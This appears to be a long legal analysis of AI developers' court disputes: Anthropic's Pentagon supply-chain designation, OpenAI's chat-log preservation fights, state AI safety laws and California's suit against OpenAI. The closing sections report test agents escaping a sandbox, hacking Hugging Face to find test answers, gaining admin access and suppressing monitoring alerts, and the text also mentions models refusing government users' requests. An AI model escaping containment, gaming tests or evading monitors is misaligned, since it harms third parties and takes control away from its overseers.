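Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code protects the military's most sensitive computer systems from sabotage by "an adversary", and a supplier can challenge its use in a federal trial court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person", and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

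| | San Francisco trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Other measures in the case | Trump's order to agencies; Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | None |
| First ruling | Judge blocked the measures on 26 March | Judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
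| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2-1 (25 September) |
| In force in late November | No | Yes |

### The San Francisco judgment

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction within three weeks. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

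Officials' own words were the strongest evidence against the government. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have led to the same measures even without any public statements. But it also said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company the measures.

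The security argument failed too. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version first. Anthropic also could not see whether the department was obeying the usage policy. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that the department had not explained why milder measures would fail and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

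Lin blocked the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin did not order the department to buy Claude. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) quotes her as saying that the department remains free to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

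The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April they left the designation in place. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's supply of AI during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision relies on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude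 would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The majority contradicted Lin on free speech, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. The majority wrote that it was up to the president and the secretary to decide how to balance the technology's risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

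Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse's summary of her opinion concerns the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

The difference between the two laws explains only part of the judges' disagreement. Lin's case included the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contained the clearest signs of retaliation. The judges also read similar facts differently. The best-documented refusal happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor had questioned Claude's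 use, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

The majority still had a reasonable concern, because testing cannot reveal every situation in which a model might refuse an order, but that concern applies to every developer's models. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

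#### What is in force

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

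Until then, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers. Both permissions depend on Lin's judgment, which the government can still try to overturn. Its appeal of her March injunction was still pending in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

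### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Civilian agencies followed Trump's order within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything related to the company. These losses count as ordered changes, although Lin's injunction lifted the civilian agencies' restrictions a month later.

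More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. Some of this caution went further than the law required. The Justice Department told her court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a military system under a general licence, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. But those assurances concerned the section 3252 designation, and a contractor can't safely assume they apply to the designation still in force.

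Anthropic estimated in court filings that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its revenue rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to roughly $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, although the June export directive also interrupted sales. The injunction had suspended most of the measures by early April, so this growth does not disprove the estimate, but it does show that Anthropic could grow very fast without the Pentagon. The cancelled agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than two days of sales at the second-quarter rate.

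Refusing the Pentagon may even have brought in customers. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after Hegseth's announcement, probably because of the publicity, but nobody has shown how many of the new users stayed or paid.

Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies going public have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk, so the warning is weak evidence of how much business Anthropic has lost.

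Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company briefed several agencies on its Mythos model in the spring and gave some of them access. News reports in April said that NASA and the NSA had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which was defending the company's exclusion in court at the time.

Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure. During the negotiations, before Hegseth threatened the designation, it had responded to a customer's demand by offering to drop most of its other restrictions. The talks ended without an agreement.

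### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. Its contract allows use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said it also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI amended the contract in early March to say that the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had agreed to the lawful-use standard by late February. In April, *The Information* reported that Google had signed a similar agreement.

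| Developer | Permitted use | Known limits | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 terms) | Specified uses | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, by contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by contract and through its own safety software |
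| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google has no veto over lawful operations |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None published | Not public |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the department's policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that satisfies the policy could therefore satisfy the contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, which would stop the department from loosening the limit by changing its policy. Outsiders cannot check this fully because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract.

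The technical limits are more substantial. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, which makes it harder to install them on a drone, and it runs its own safety software. Some of its staff have security clearances and can monitor how the system works. These measures appear to give OpenAI more practical ability to interrupt military use than Anthropic had. The department probably accepted OpenAI's terms and designated Anthropic because OpenAI accepted the principle of all lawful uses and avoided a public fight. If the department's main fear had been a supplier that could switch off a model during an operation, it is hard to see why it would have treated OpenAI more favorably.

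In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

#### Staff protests

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in February supporting Anthropic's two limits. Employees of both companies also filed briefs for Anthropic in a personal capacity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly signed its agreement.

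The protests probably had a small effect. They may have encouraged OpenAI to amend its contract, but users and the press were also criticising the company at the time. Google's staff had more success in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, and the company let the contract expire. By 2026 the government had shown that it might punish a company for refusing, and rivals were ready to take the work.

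### Should the supplier or the military set the limits?

The department's best argument is that once commanders depend on a model in their planning, an unelected supplier that forbids some lawful uses has influence over operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty just by keeping such control. On this view, Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do, and a supplier should either accept their decisions or not sell.

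Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows better than its customer where a model fails. Its limit on weapons fits this argument, much as an engine maker can refuse to certify an engine for conditions it has not tested. The surveillance limit is harder to defend on technical grounds, because Claude may be good at surveillance. Anthropic based that limit on a judgement about civil liberties and a gap in the law. Elected lawmakers have a better claim than a company to fill that gap, but until they do, a company can reasonably decline to help exploit it.

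Dependence on a supplier is a good reason for the military to switch to another, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to declare that supplier a security risk. The department said it needed the designation to keep Claude out of subcontractors' work, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with excluded subcontractors and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

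### A supplier's four choices

A developer that accepts all lawful uses keeps the contract and avoids a confrontation, but it then depends on the law, and on how officials interpret it, to prevent uses it opposes. It may also lose employees who joined because of its principles. A small company that relies on government revenue may have no realistic alternative.

Technical limits can protect more than a written promise because the developer can see whether they work. The developer can supply models only through its own cloud, keep cleared engineers involved, or agree with the customer on tests that a model must pass before it controls anything dangerous. Each measure also gives the military a reason to worry about depending on the developer. The developer can reduce this worry by agreeing in advance on how exceptions work and promising never to withdraw a model during an operation.

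A company that refuses should do so before the customer depends on its model. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract because it had many other customers, but it did not expect the government to target those customers too. A supplier should therefore estimate how much of its revenue comes from companies that also work for the military, which may far exceed its own government sales. It might also keep the negotiations private. Doing so would probably have reduced the risk of retaliation against Anthropic, but the company's free-speech claim depended on its public statements.

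Anthropic obtained an injunction against the broadest measures 17 days after suing and regained access to civilian agencies. It has not regained its military work, and even a victory before the full D.C. Circuit would not require the department to buy Claude. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the September ruling exposes other American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, developers that want to keep limits on military use will have to negotiate knowing that the department can lawfully exclude them from both its own work and its contractors' military work.

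## Keeping records and handing them over in court

In a San Francisco lawsuit, Anthropic used a Pentagon official's memo to help prove that the government had retaliated against it. Opponents can use a developer's own records against it in the same way. Once a developer expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records, which for a chatbot company can include conversations it has promised users it will delete.

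### The duty to preserve evidence

In US federal courts, a company's duty to preserve records begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. Its lawyers then send a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting relevant messages and files. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the company to take "reasonable steps" to preserve data, but not to keep everything, and judges weigh the cost of keeping data against its likely value.

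The penalty for losing data depends on intent. If a company was careless and its opponent can't get the data elsewhere, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

An ordinary hold covers a limited group of employees. A hold on chat logs can cover hundreds of millions of people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit, some of whom have a legal right to have their data erased. A preservation order settles the conflict, at least in the court that issues it, and the company then has to act the same day:

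1. Stop deletion. Engineers have to find and pause every process that erases covered data, including automatic expiry.
2. Separate the data, so that nobody uses it for ordinary work such as training.
3. Limit access to the few people who need it to comply with the order.
4. Tell users. A company that goes on promising deletion may be deceiving them.
5. Ask for a narrower order, with evidence of what the current one costs and which data is irrelevant.

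OpenAI had to do all of this in 2025.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* and the other newspapers suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT gives their articles to users. The newspapers could sample tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had stored, but they suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the conversation afterwards, in which case the stored chats would understate the copying.

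Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside the deleted chats or make them anonymous. On 12 May the newspapers asked again, accusing OpenAI of deleting large batches of data in response to events in the lawsuit. Wang granted the request the next day, before OpenAI had answered the accusation. Wang's *Order* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not said whether it would keep the deleted chats without a court order. If OpenAI had offered in January to set aside a sample of them, it might have avoided the much broader order in May.

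The order covered all output logs that OpenAI would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required the deletion. Twenty-three days after the order, OpenAI said in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and to most use of the API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing any of their data. OpenAI also said it kept the affected chats in a separate system, open only to a small legal and security team.

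Within three days, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and she refused. OpenAI (2025) then filed an objection with Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, arguing that the newspapers had no evidence that users deleted chats to hide copying. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering, and that it had told the *Times*' lawyers about its deletion policy in February 2024, ten months before they complained. Its best argument was that this theory did not apply to the API, which Wang had kept in the order, because customers there cannot delete individual conversations.

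Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That is a low standard for an order affecting so many people, but an appeal against a magistrate judge's ruling on evidence succeeds only if the ruling was clearly wrong or contrary to law.

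#### What went back to normal

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing preservation duty from 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

| Data | Under the order | After 26 September 2025 |
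|---|---|---|
| New deletions in ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Kept | Erased within 30 days, as before |
| New API data | Kept | Erased after 30 days, as before |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers with zero retention | Not covered | No change |
| Chats already set aside, from Europe | Kept | No duty to keep them |
| Chats already set aside, from elsewhere | Kept | Still kept |
| Accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, mostly news sites | Kept | Still kept, wherever the user is |

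The stored chats date back to April 2025, presumably because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day period when the order arrived. The dispute did not change OpenAI's ordinary retention policy. The order therefore had a large but temporary effect on OpenAI's operations, though the company must continue to store and protect the stored chats.

OpenAI may also have lost customers because a court overrode its promises to delete data. The software developer Willison (2025) called this a "massive competitive disadvantage", since businesses using the API could switch to a supplier that could still keep such promises. There are no public figures on how many did.

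### Handing over 20 million chats

The duty to keep chats is separate from the duty to hand them over. The second dispute was about whether OpenAI had to hand over a sample of 20 million chats from those it stores in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had itself proposed that number when the newspapers wanted 120 million, but it later offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

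OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the newspapers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with their claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. But the newspapers wanted to use the sample to estimate how often chats involved their articles, so they needed the irrelevant chats too. If 2,000 chats in the sample involved their articles, the same rate across 20 billion stored chats would mean two million. Wang also thought that chats without any copied text could bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence.

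Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected the argument that the order would invade users' privacy. He relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the chats. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he also reasoned that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, and that no rule requires a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

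Removing names is the weakest of these safeguards. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critique of the ruling, argues that people can trace much of almost any large "anonymised" dataset back to individuals with a little work. In 2006, the *Times*'s own reporters identified a woman in Georgia from search queries that AOL had published without names. Anyone could see AOL's data, but only the lawyers and experts in this case may see the chats, so the main danger is a leak, and each copy adds to that danger.

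On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million chats, from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). These may be better evidence than the original sample, because a filter hides how readily the model would otherwise copy. OpenAI had only recently discovered the chats, and the two sides still had to agree on privacy terms (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*).

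#### The request for sanctions

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled evidence in the case. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data, and in May 2025 that it would have to build a system to search its chat logs. They say an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026 contradicted both statements. They also accuse the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete some after the preservation order. The key testimony is redacted in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the accusation is.

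The newspapers want Wang to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats in its defence and to find that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. The jury would have to accept that finding, so OpenAI could lose a central factual dispute because of how it kept its records, whatever the records contain.

OpenAI responded on 14 August that the news plaintiffs had mischaracterised events in their motion for discovery sanctions and were complaining about routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). There was no public record of a ruling by early December.

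The dispute has been expensive for both sides. The newspapers count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings over this evidence. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the *Times* has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including one against the search company Perplexity.

### The 42-state subpoena

New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 as part of the investigation by 42 states. Besides the records mentioned earlier, the subpoena demanded documents on user retention and "model sycophancy", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public days earlier, at a valuation that Stan puts at $852 billion.

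Records on engagement and advertising could show whether OpenAI earned more when people talked to ChatGPT for longer. Tests for flattery could show whether staff knew, before releasing a model, that it encouraged dependence. Documents about minors and health data could show how much the company knew about the users most at risk. With evidence of all three, a state could argue that OpenAI understood a danger, profited from it and told parents the product was safe.

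After a subpoena of this kind, the company's lawyers usually negotiate search terms and dates with the state, then hand over documents in batches. The state may also question employees under oath. States in a joint investigation often share what they receive. New York often settles through an "assurance of discontinuance", in which the company promises to stop a practice. Before suing over deceptive practices, New York must normally give five days' notice.

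Eight states sued OpenAI four months after the subpoena, but it is not publicly known whether they used documents from New York's investigation. A state can sue without such documents, as Florida did when it filed its complaint in the same month that New York began requesting records. New York was not known to have sued by mid-November. The subpoena's only certain effect is that OpenAI must preserve and search for a wide range of internal documents, which counts as an ordered change.

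### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has used the same power against others. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2025, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported that October. In US civil cases, a lawyer can subpoena someone outside the case without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects, the lawyer must go to court to enforce the subpoena.

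Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to him at home. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate the bill's supporters. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for the names of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, and that insurers later refused to cover the group.

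Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know whether he was funding them. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position, so asking about its funding was reasonable. Calvin's complaint is convincing about the request for Encode's messages on a state safety bill, which had much less to do with Musk's claims. Even an OpenAI executive, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

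Encode refused to hand over the messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded to Encode's objections. OpenAI may therefore have learned little, while small groups had to pay lawyers and spend time on a case they were not parties to.

### Do employees write less down?

An employee who worries that a model is dangerous has some reason not to put it in writing, because the message may appear in a complaint years later as proof that the company knew. Developers' staff have seen colleagues' writing turn up in lawsuits. A cofounder's message about pirated books hurt Anthropic in *Bartz*, and Wang's March order also gave the newspapers parts of the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had already become evidence in Musk's case. Involving a lawyer may not keep messages out of court either. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share messages about deleted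 training datasets, rejecting the company's claim that they were privileged (Konnath, 2025, *OpenAI Attys Must Share Internal Comms In Copyright MDL*).

There is no direct public evidence that fear of legal discovery has made a frontier developer's employees write less about AI risk. No developer is known to have told its staff to do so, and no published study has measured the effect. The closest thing is an allegation by OpenAI, xAI's opponent in an antitrust case. In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that xAI had its staff use messaging tools that automatically delete messages, Bloomberg reported. The allegation concerns business communications, not warnings about safety.

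Better evidence that companies avoid keeping written records comes from outside AI development. In October 2025 a Washington judge found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block findings about harm to teenagers on its social networks. Google's employees used chats that were automatically deleted. These examples make it plausible that AI developers do something similar, but a policy of not writing things down is hard to prove from documents.

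Keeping too few records also carries legal risks. Judge Alsup held gaps in Anthropic's records against it, and a company that never wrote down a danger will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Companies will probably keep formal test results, because engineers need them and some safety laws require them. Early, uncertain warnings are more likely to be missing from the record, since an employee's hunch looks terrible in court if it turns out to be right and the company ignored it. A developer can reduce this problem by asking staff to separate facts from guesses and to record what the company did about each warning. It should also set its deletion periods before a dispute begins, when nobody can call them a cover-up.

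Legislators could protect some safety reports from use in court. Congress did this for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which shields certain internal analyses of medical errors but leaves patients' ordinary records available. A similar law for AI might encourage employees to report problems sooner. It might also keep bereaved families from getting the documents they need to show what a company knew, so it would have to leave test results, user complaints and chat logs open to discovery.

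## Writing safety policies that can be enforced or used as evidence

Any plaintiff can quote what a developer has published about safety, while an employee's private warning reaches a court only if someone obtains it. The most important of these publications is usually the safety framework, a policy covering the dangers the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Until 2026, a US developer that broke its own framework risked little more than bad publicity, but California can now fine the largest developers for doing so.

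### How voluntary policies became legal duties

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the original idea to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, but no government could enforce the promise.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no safety standard of its own, so each developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they need. The framework must cover "catastrophic risks", meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer can weaken its framework, but it must publish any material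 change, with reasons, within 30 days.

New York's legislature passed a tougher law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law, and they passed those changes in early 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
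|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Required documents | A safety framework, reviewed every year; a report with each new model; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | A similar framework and model reports, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
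| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws probably matter more because they make companies write documents that a state can use as evidence in a bigger case.

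California's reporting duty is also narrow. A developer that loses control of a model must report this as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may meet none of these conditions.

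No penalty under SB 53 was on public record by early December 2026. The best-known accusation came in February, when The Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework required. *Fortune* reported OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that was strong at hacking and could also work alone for long periods. California took no known action. An ambiguous sentence can therefore protect a company from a penalty, though with some damage to its reputation.

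### The federal effort to override state laws

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. A group of 36 attorneys general from both parties had opposed the provision in a letter that November, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

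President Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still had to win lawsuits or persuade states to back down.

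The clearest result is in Colorado, where the Justice Department moved to join xAI's case and enforcement of the state's AI Act stopped. New York's weakened RAISE Act may be another result. Hochul signed it about a week after Trump's order, but technology companies had been lobbying against the original version for months, so it is hard to separate the order's influence from theirs.

No court is known to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and Congress has not overridden them. The three main federal bills would leave stronger state laws in force. A developer that delays compliance in the hope that the federal government will override these laws therefore takes a considerable risk.

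### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

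EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) gives the best account of the attack's scale. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. California alleges that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, which would average about 25 actions each. OpenAI reported in August that the agents were looking for the answers to their test questions, so they were cheating on a test rather than following an instruction to attack.

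OpenAI's failure to notice is harder to excuse. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. California says there were earlier signs. It alleges that in May and June OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages.

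### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). His office served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. OpenAI had already made safety promises to the state in 2025, when Bonta agreed not to oppose its restructuring.

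The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is a much older claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, property or safety of many people. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes.

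Besides Hugging Face and the incidents in May and June, the state alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. It says OpenAI privately admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

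#### How OpenAI's statements help the state

Bonta uses OpenAI's statements in two ways. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely. If that was untrue, the assurances were deceptive, and the state does not have to prove that anyone lost money by believing them. The state also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it had made for nearly a decade, as proof that the company knew the danger and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

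A defendant's knowledge matters in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for home use while knowing it was dangerous. Unlike those companies, OpenAI was trying to contain the danger, in its case its agents, but its warnings will make it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted an escape.

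Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own research: a disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a paper a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise.

#### What the state wants and how OpenAI answers

California is asking for an order to end the alleged nuisance, repayment of profits from the risky practices, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. Counting 80 losses of control would produce $200,000, while counting a misleading statement once for each of a million users would produce $2.5 billion. California courts have accepted counts of the second kind. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing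 of surgical mesh.

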